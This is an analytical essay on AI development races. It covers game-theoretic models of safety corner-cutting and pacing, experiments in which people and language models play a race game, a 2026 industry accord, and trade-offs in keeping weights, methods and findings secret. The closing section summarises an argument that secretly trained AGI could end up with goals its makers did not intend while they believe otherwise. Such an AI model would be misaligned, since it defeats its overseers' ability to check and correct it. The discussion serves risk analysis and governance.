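### Where belief in a fast takeoff comes in

Takeoff speed isn't a variable in this model, but it affects what the teams expect. Expecting a fast takeoff mainly raises enmity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out in 2014 that a slow takeoff could give competitors time to catch up, and that commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems. Second place would then be worth something, but if takeoff lasts weeks and ends in a decisive strategic advantage, the loser expects to get nothing and enmity approaches 1.

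This can happen between developers who have no quarrel with each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) separates two sources of enmity. One is existing rivalry. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is how much the technology would let the winner do to the loser. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take many safety risks to be first with a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. Belief in a fast takeoff raises enmity through the second source. If it moves two teams from enmity 0.5 to enmity 1, the risk in the table rises from 42% to 67% when they know each other's capabilities, and from 0% to 50% when they know nothing.

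The belief may also make cutting corners more rewarding. A month of testing is a small part of a six-year takeoff, but a team that skips it in a ten-week takeoff might win as a result. The model represents this as a lower weight on capability, and halving that weight raises the risk from 67% to 83%. A fast takeoff could also have the opposite effect. If the leader is a year ahead when a ten-week takeoff begins, the runner-up can't catch up by skipping precautions, and the leader has no need to skip any. Which effect is larger depends on how close the competitors are, so a plan that cites both a close race and a fast takeoff describes the most dangerous combination.

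Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by setting the odds of winning at $e^{mg}$ to 1, where $g$ is a team's lead in score, $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, and $e$ is the mathematical constant (about 2.718). At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by more. In their main example (enmity 0.9, capability weight 1.44), open information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6, and riskier when it is above 6.

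They expect people who foresee rapid progress to believe in high decisiveness too, and use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a weapon. Spending rose until the project took 0.4% of national output in 1944, and the first test went ahead although Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but America had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity regardless of what the physicists believed about uranium.

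In all these models, the teams act on what they expect. Two developers who believe in a fast takeoff cut the same corners on safety whether or not they are right, and the resulting danger is just as real. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may raise risk without any benefit.

Agreements can lower enmity again. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by each developer to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that both teams value as highly as their own success, effective enmity halves, and the risk under open information falls from 67% to 42%. Bova and colleagues admit that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would enforce its promise. This weakness matters most in a fast takeoff that gives the winner a decisive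 advantage, which is also when the promise is most needed.

### Short races and long ones

Developers may also imitate whoever seems to be doing well, without calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who do this. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but risks a setback that wipes out its winnings.

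Which strategy spreads among developers depends on the length of the race. In the main example, developers share a benefit of 4 each round, and the final prize is 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 a round, so speed matters most. In a race of a million rounds, it averages 0.01 a round, so the benefit from each round matters far more. With a 60% risk of a setback, developers who ignore safety take over in short races, while safe and conditionally safe ones take over in long races.

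Two thresholds describe the short race. Let $v$ be the speed of unsafe development and $p$ the risk of a setback, and count only the prize. When two safe developers meet, each expects half the prize. Two unsafe ones also expect half each, but they get it $v$ times as fast and keep it with probability $1 - p$. Everyone is better off being safe if

$$1 > v(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{v},$$

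which is 33% at a speed of 1.5. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Adding up what each kind earns against both kinds of opponent, safe behaviour spreads only if

$$\frac{1}{2} > \frac{3}{2}\,v(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v},$$

which is 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all do better by being careful, and carelessness spreads anyway. With more than two competitors this range grows, and the zone in which safety spreads by itself disappears. Below 33%, carelessness pays for the group as well as for the individual, so Han and colleagues warn against regulating every race in the same way.

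The length of this race is the time until somebody wins the prize, which depends more on timelines than on takeoff speed. A developer who expects a fast takeoff in twenty years is in a long race for a very large prize. The model therefore applies most clearly to developers who expect AI to arrive soon and the winner to take everything.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played a version of this game in pairs. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option, and their general attitude to risk made no significant difference either. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These last two patterns come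 from exploratory analysis, not preregistered tests, and players who suffered a setback lost only their winnings from a game. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that competitors will slow down once they understand the danger.

### When disaster drops out of the calculation

It seems natural that a large enough disaster would stop the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might have no effect. Tan considers two players who must decide whether to deploy a powerful AI first. Let $V$ be the value of the AI, $I$ the cost of deploying it, $p$ the chance that it is safe, and $D$ the damage each player suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

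$$\text{first: } pV - (1-p)D - I, \qquad \text{second: } -(1-p)D.$$

The damage appears in the payoffs for both acting and waiting, because a global disaster harms a player who waited as much as one who acted. It therefore cancels when a player compares the two payoffs, and moving first is better whenever $V$ exceeds $I/p$.

With $p = 0.5$, $I = 10$ and $D = 100$, each player wants to move first once the AI is worth more than 20, but deploying it is better than having no AI only if it is worth more than 120. If it is worth 60, moving first yields −30 and moving second −50, so both players try to move first even though they expect a loss. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". Doubling the damage leaves the lower limit at 20 and raises the upper one to 220, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players deploy against their own interest. Tan concludes that even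 a serious accident wouldn't slow the race unless it changed the payoffs.

Moving first has an extra benefit for a player that thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts the chances at 50% and 40%, the extra benefit is $0.1D$, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the damage $D$ is 50, the player deploys once its AI is worth 10 instead of 20. If the damage is 100, it deploys an AI worth nothing. Greater potential damage therefore makes the player deploy sooner. Tan connects this result with the unilateralist's curse, in which the actor who most overrates an act decides for everyone, and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The reasoning is sound if the difference in safety is real, but both players can believe they are the safer one. Both then deploy sooner, and at least one of them is wrong.

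The payoff for moving second assumes that the rival deploys at once, with no more safety research than the first player had, and $D$ cancels only under that assumption. Elsewhere in Tan's model the chance of safety rises with time, so if both players waited, disaster would become less likely and $D$ would no longer cancel. Tan openly assumes that the race is already under way and that the other side will accelerate by default. The result therefore holds for a developer who knows that a rival is about to deploy, but it doesn't support one who merely suspects it. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would relieve the pressure for as long as it showed that the rival was far from ready.

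The size of the disaster matters again when holding back reduces the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reworks the model of Armstrong and colleagues so that catastrophe can be worse than losing. Each of two states either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and makes its AI safe. For two equally capable states with a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that pausing is the best reply to a pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is best even if the other state races. Between those figures, the states face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody will probably put the ratio well above 1.6. However, the 15% is a rough estimate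 based on surveys of researchers, and the states' choices depend on how bad their governments believe a catastrophe would be.

### What the models assume

In most of these models each team chooses once. Armstrong and colleagues solve directly for the equilibrium, and Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment. Real developers watch each other for years and adjust. Some models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let racers respond to each other over time, and in these some conditions favour pacing.

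Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity and draw every capability from the same range, but real competitors have lasting differences. *Safety Not Guaranteed* treats the leader and the laggard separately, and finds that a laggard with little capability, or one facing only a moderately hostile competitor, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. An average over evenly matched teams may therefore overstate the danger when one developer is far ahead. The original model also counts only the winner's precautions, so it may understate the danger if losers can cause disasters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that everyone takes less care when the loser's tests are also dangerous, because each team then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

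The result depends most on the assumed trade-off between safety and speed, which also has the least evidence behind it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the trade-off a central assumption of its own case and cites Armstrong and colleagues among those who have argued for it. But Armstrong and colleagues built it into the score $c - s$ and didn't test it. Some precautions surely slow a developer down, such as delaying a release to run more tests. Others may make up for the lost time, because a model that reliably does what its developer wants is also more useful. Halving the amount that full safety slows a team has the same effect in the model as doubling the weight on capability, so two teams at enmity 1 who know each other's strength would face a risk of 42% instead of 67%. Safety methods that slow developers less would therefore help even when both developers believe that the loser gets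 nothing.

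## Checking whether rivals can hold back

AI developers can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up, so restraint may be possible even in a race. People who defend racing often say that restraint is impossible because rivals will press on if one developer slows down. Models in which each team chooses only once lend this some support, but they leave out those rewards and punishments.

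### When pacing can last

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Speed runs from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the capability level that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Nothing goes wrong while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a disaster hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause, the hazard remains until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

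A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate $\beta$. Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Pacing means that two equal firms move along the threshold together at speed $g$, and that a firm slightly ahead waits for the other. Which of these can last depends on the hazard that racing firms would face:

| Hazard while racing | What can last |
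|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, neither firm wants restraint. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is larger than that, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

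Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's example $g$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. Per unit of its starting profit, each firm then gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.3448 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But racing can last because neither firm can end it alone, and a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.3396. Pacing can also last if each firm knows that breaking away would set off a permanent race.

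Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. A fast takeoff can favour either racing or pacing. If safety research falls further behind and $g$ drops to 0.05, the cutoffs rise to 0.95 and 1.9, so a hazard of 0.9 leaves only racing. But a takeoff that leaves safety research so far behind would probably also be more dangerous, and the higher hazard would favour pacing. A fast takeoff alone therefore doesn't show that rivals will race.

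### What hidden progress does to pacing

These results assume that each firm can see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new model inside the company for a fixed lag before releasing it, so rivals learn of the model only on release. A firm that stops holding back can then race for the whole lag before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it has built even if the rival races from then on.

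With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can last only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. By the end of a lag that long, when its rival's response reaches the market, a cheat's profits have risen to about 84% above what pacing would have earned. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough for pacing to last, and above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any lag. Secrecy therefore matters most between the cutoffs, where pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. A developer that hides its best models because it thinks rivals will never hold back may be removing the conditions under which they would. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator work inside the company.

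The model's assumption that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies makes pacing look easier than it is. Real developers disagree about the threshold, so a firm that honestly thinks its next AI system is safe may appear to be cheating. But the assumption that firms care only about profit makes pacing look harder, because firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would hold back sooner.

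### How much speed the contest adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing laboratories go than they would under a common rule. It defines takeoff as the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three laboratories each devote a fixed share of their computing power, which they choose, to capability research. They use 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

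Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Under a common rule, the required reduction equals the monthly discount rate $r$, which is 0.25%. For a racing laboratory it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3 \times 0.25\% + 7.5\% \times 2 \times 0.5 = 8.25\%,$$

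where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start helps, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is three times the discount rate because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. A racing laboratory therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three would demand together.

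| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory holds back alone | 0.06% (its rivals 35%) | not given | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

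When one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. This achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. Defenders of racing are right that restraint by one laboratory achieves little, but joint restraint could achieve much more.

Sharing all capability findings immediately would also remove the motive to race, because no laboratory could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would advance all the others, so each would weigh the full danger of going faster, and Gan finds that they would settle at the same pace as under the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it reaches foreign rivals too. In this model, catastrophe means losing control of AI, so the result doesn't account for harm that other people might do with the published findings.

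The 75% risk is an assumption. Gan takes it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose a 50% share. If the assumed risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, which is still a large improvement but much smaller in percentage points than in the 75% case.

The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, which include much of what people mean by a fast takeoff. A shorter takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so hurrying through a dangerous stage helps more, and no strength of contest makes 50% capability research the laboratories' best choice. With the contest strength from the 18-month case, laboratories in a nine-month takeoff raise capability research to the 95% limit. They finish in seven months with a 77% chance of catastrophe,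 compared with 63 months and 9.8% under a common rule. A short takeoff therefore seems to make coordination harder without making it less valuable, but this result assumes that the contest strength from the longer takeoff still applies.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find conditions in which restraint lasts without outside enforcement. The results differ mainly because Gan's laboratories choose a speed once and keep it, so a cheat never faces a response, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see cheating and respond to it. A planner who says that pledges are worthless is therefore assuming that rivals can't detect cheating in time or won't respond to it.

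### The White House Accord

Leading AI companies have also made a voluntary agreement, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Gan's account, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

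The accord would not change how much each laboratory gains from speed, so in Gan's model the race continues at the same pace. The audits might lead laboratories to do more safety work. But if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would all put the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

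Auditors could also let rivals see what a company has built but not released, which would shorten the lag that makes pacing fragile. But Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. All six signatories are American, so we can't tell from the accord whether a Chinese developer would hold back.

### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

Governments may weigh a catastrophe more heavily than firms do, since they stand to lose more than profits. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, two equally matched states can face a trust dilemma. The formulas also cover unequal states, where a lead can make restraint easier.

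Take a leader that would win 73% of the time if both states behaved alike. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs 5. A state that races wins more often but has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. With a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, the expected payoffs (leader first, follower second) are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
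|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.09, 0.06 |
| Leader races | 0.09, −0.62 | −0.13, −0.52 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader does better by pausing. The follower knows this, and it pauses too because it gets a payoff of 0.27 by pausing and 0.06 by racing. A moratorium is therefore the only stable outcome, and neither state has to trust the other's goodwill. Two equal states with the same fear of catastrophe, by contrast, could end up either pausing or racing.

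A larger lead isn't always better. If the leader would win 88% of the time and the loss from a catastrophe is only 3, the leader still pauses but the follower races, because safe development gives it so little chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". Whether a lead helps therefore depends on how much the follower fears a catastrophe.

The model makes a pause unusually attractive, because a state that pauses makes its AI perfectly safe and can still win. Each state also chooses only once, so neither can cheat later. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at assumptions that favour a moratorium.

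### What people do in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in July 2026 in which real people had to choose between speed and safety. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds in theory. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The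 chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser faced no setback.

Consider only players who always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, and let $p$ be the maximum risk. Two safe players each expect half the prize plus nine points, or 59. If one of them switches to Unsafe, it expects 121.6 but keeps it only with probability $1-p$. Safe play therefore lasts if

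$$59 \ge 121.6(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge 0.515.$$

Two unsafe players each expect $68(1-p)$, and one that switches to Safe expects only 5.4. Unsafe play therefore lasts if

$$68(1-p) \ge 5.4, \quad\text{or}\quad p \le 0.921.$$

Between 0.515 and 0.921, either kind of play sustains itself, much as racing and pacing do between Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% fall in this range, and the 10% group is far below it.

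From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The 10% group differed significantly from the other two, which roughly fits the thresholds. But the researchers had instead predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and they added the 10% group only after seeing how people played.

The thresholds are also less reliable because they leave out players who copy their opponent. When players can copy, always playing safe is never an equilibrium. At 10% and 60%, players do best to start with Unsafe, while at 90% they do best to start safely and then copy. The 60% and 90% groups should therefore have behaved clearly differently, but they didn't.

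Participants did copy their opponents, however. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. All these findings are exploratory. The game also punished only winners, so a player could avoid the danger by staying slightly behind. Staying behind would not protect anyone from a disaster that harms everyone.

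Results from language models are much less consistent. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game in August with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. Individual models also varied less than people did. The researchers grouped similar games into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. In the models tested this way, adding a sentence to the prompt about the player's attitude to risk changed the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

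It isn't clear how well these models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, small model, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of play. When a planner asks a language model to play a rival government, its answers may therefore reflect the model and the prompt more than the government.

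### Telling which situation applies

A rival that is racing now may still be able to hold back. Between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, firms that expect each other to race will race, even though each would prefer that both pace. The fact that everyone is already racing therefore doesn't show that restraint is impossible. A planner also needs evidence about what the rival wants and what it can see.

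Growth rates give a rough guide to whether a firm prefers racing or pacing. Suppose racing doubles both firms' profits every year and pacing raises them by half. A firm that cares only about profit then does better by pacing if racing carries more than a 25% chance of disaster each year, since $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$. That threshold is high, and a developer that expects much less danger will probably race unless a law stops it or it also cares about harm to others. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing frontier AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, but a planner who assumes that these companies prefer to race should explain why the statements are insincere.

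For a government, the useful figure is the largest risk of catastrophe it would accept to win rather than lose safely. A state that would accept at most 17% treats catastrophe as five times as bad as winning is good, as in the worked case above. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds imply that, between equal states, a state that would accept more than about 39% races even if its rival pauses, and one that would accept less than about 10% pauses even if its rival races. Speeches, budgets and safety rules give only indirect evidence of these limits, but they are better evidence than the fact that a rival is building AI.

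The planner also needs to know how far a rival could get without anyone noticing. The time horizons METR measures double about every 3.6 months, so a company that keeps its best model internal for four months could be more than one doubling ahead of what outsiders see. If evaluators inside the company report within weeks, it can make much less progress unnoticed, and the threat of a response is a stronger deterrent.

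If these answers don't settle whether rivals can hold back, a developer can try a small, reversible slowdown that rivals can verify, and offer to continue only if they match it. A match would be good evidence that restraint is possible. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the rival might want a race or might just doubt the offer. The developer would have to improve verification and try again before drawing a conclusion. A developer that keeps its progress secret can't run this test, because its rivals can't see whether it has slowed down.

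## Deciding what to keep secret, and from whom

A developer that wants rivals to see its restraint could announce what its best model can do while still restricting access to the model itself. A plan that calls for secrecy is therefore too vague to judge unless it specifies what to hide and from whom.

There are five main things a developer might keep secret. The first is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model. The second is the research methods used to build the model, and the third is its capability levels, meaning what it can do. The fourth is safety findings, which include flaws, accidents and evidence about whether the model can be trusted. The fifth is the existence of a whole project. The table gives the main reason for and against hiding each one.

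| What is hidden | From rivals | From criminals | From governments | From outside scientists | From the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | For: a copy erases the lead. Against: rivals can still train their own. | For: a thief can remove the safeguards. Against: almost nothing. | For: every extra copy is a target. Against: some inspections need the model itself. | For: more people could leak it. Against: some research must look inside the model. | For: nobody can recall a published copy. Against: the owner keeps all the power. |
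| Research methods | For: a good idea saves them months. Against: they may find it anyway. | For: cheap methods put more within reach. Against: few criminals can pay for large training runs. | For: officials may leak them. Against: regulators can't judge what they don't understand. | For: rivals read papers too. Against: mistakes go unchallenged. | For: publication reaches rivals and criminals. Against: nobody else can build alternatives. |
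| Capability levels | For: news of a breakthrough may spur them on. Against: they can't match restraint they can't see. | For: results show which abilities to exploit. Against: defenders need the same warning. | For: officials might seize the project. Against: they have no time to prepare. | For: results hint at methods. Against: nobody checks the tests. | For: it avoids panic. Against: voters have no say. |
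| Safety findings | For: some also improve capabilities. Against: rivals repeat the accident. | For: an unfixed flaw is a ready-made attack. Against: users can't protect themselves. | For: fear of penalties discourages candid reports. Against: regulators act on false comfort. | For: details of attacks spread. Against: fewer people work on a fix. | For: criminals read public reports. Against: the company judges its own case. |
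| The project's existence | For: it avoids provoking a race or an attack. Against: data centres are hard to hide, and discovery looks hostile. | For: thieves don't know where to look. Against: fewer people would notice a theft. | For: it avoids closure. Against: nobody can hold the project to the law. | For: fewer people could leak it. Against: the builders get no independent advice. | For: it avoids protest. Against: a few people decide for everyone. |

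### Information that does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) makes the general case for secrecy by cataloguing the ways true information can do harm when it spreads. Some hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Model weights are this kind of hazard. An idea can also be hazardous without any details. For example, once other countries learn that a nuclear bomb works, they know their own effort could succeed. Drawing attention to public information can also make it more dangerous, because it helps an attacker choose among countless options. A developer that protects its code but announces that a new training method works therefore keeps only part of the secret.

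Bostrom also notes that military research can strengthen the enemy through spies, leaks or observation. He suggests that secrets may leak faster as the gap between the two sides grows. If nobody can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead, a leader who speeds up doesn't gain a longer lead, and both sides just get more destructive weapons sooner. A leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might then do best to advance only as fast as needed to keep an acceptable lead. Bostrom offers this as a possibility, without measurements, but if AI secrets leak this way, a strategy of keeping a secret lead works better at a slow pace than in a sprint.

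Bostrom is also wary of suppression. A clumsy attempt to hide an idea reveals to an adversary that the idea is valuable, and rules that restrict information have often served special interests. "Secrecy breeds corruption," he writes, and he thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing about it. But openness can make people less frank. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once it began to publish detailed transcripts. A laboratory could reasonably keep its arguments about a safety decision private if it published the decision and the evidence for it.

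### Locking up weights and ideas

Model weights are the easiest thing to justify keeping secret. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A thief can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, and nobody can get it back. If a leader slows down for safety work and a less careful rival steals its model and presses on, the leader also loses the time it set aside for that work. Keeping weights secret mainly hinders outside scientists. A company can let them send inputs to a model and study the outputs without sharing the weights, which is enough for a lot of research, but not for work that examines the model's internal computations.

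Ideas are harder to keep secret, since an employee who changes jobs can take them along without copying anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, still tried to protect its own. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that research meant to make AI easier to understand and control might also make it more powerful. It also thought that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish, and that they would save the time they spent explaining their work to outsiders.

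Two years later, Soares wrote that the unpublished lines of research had largely failed, and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in that work to make it their main effort. In late 2021, MIRI published a long series of conversations about AI, including the debate with Christiano. By January 2024, it ranked policy work and public communication above research.

The failure of MIRI's secret research doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since the problem may have been too hard. But outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished ideas were ever dangerous, and therefore whether secrecy protected anyone. They also can't tell whether critics would have spotted the dead end sooner. MIRI could at least tolerate this because it was hiding ideas, but a company that hides a powerful working AI has much more to lose if nobody catches an error.

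### Telling the defenders first

A developer must also decide what to do with a model that helps both attackers and defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for software security. A laboratory decides when an attacker and a defender each get its new model, and the two then race to exploit or fix software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it.

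Each week, a side attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI it uses. A step with probability $\kappa$ takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average. The paper estimates that an attacker with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit, so it needs

$$\frac{1}{0.31} + \frac{1}{0.26} \approx 7.1 \text{ weeks}.$$

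The same calculation for the defender, with a week added for shipping the patch, gives 10.2 weeks. Repeating it for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives average times for a single flaw. These averages don't account for the fact that attackers can also work backwards from a shipped patch.

| Who has the new model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
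| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The patch comes first only if the defender alone has the new AI model. The full model adds the attacker's second route, the slow installation of patches and a penalty for delaying public release. With two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the capability estimates, a head start for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on which pair of models they compared. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used that access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release.

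The 168 days are much less certain than the order of release. Five simulated security experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly probabilities from benchmark results, and the modellers chose the penalty for delay themselves. The model also includes only one laboratory. If a rival released an equally capable AI to everyone after eight weeks, attackers would catch up then, whatever the first laboratory had planned.

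The result also depends on defenders having something to patch. If the danger is that the AI itself escapes control, the nearest equivalent to giving defenders a head start is giving outside safety researchers early access. So the result supports delaying a public release for a while, but not keeping the AI from everyone outside the company.

### Training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought that openness about AGI would set off a race that the least careful developer would win. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He guesses that the public usually hears of a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that gap because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop.

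A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo predicts that the company would tell the White House about the project early, because a president who already supports it will see a whistleblower as a traitor. He thinks the most likely result is superhuman AI that doesn't have the goals its makers intended, run by people who believe that it does. Even if they were right about the AI, they would have more power over everyone else than any group has ever had.

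His main historical example is the Manhattan Project. Its managers hid it from Congress, which was entitled to oversee it, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, which would become America's main rival, and Soviet spies kept Stalin informed. A few congressional leaders got a briefing in 1944, but Stalin still knew far more than almost any elected American outside the executive branch.

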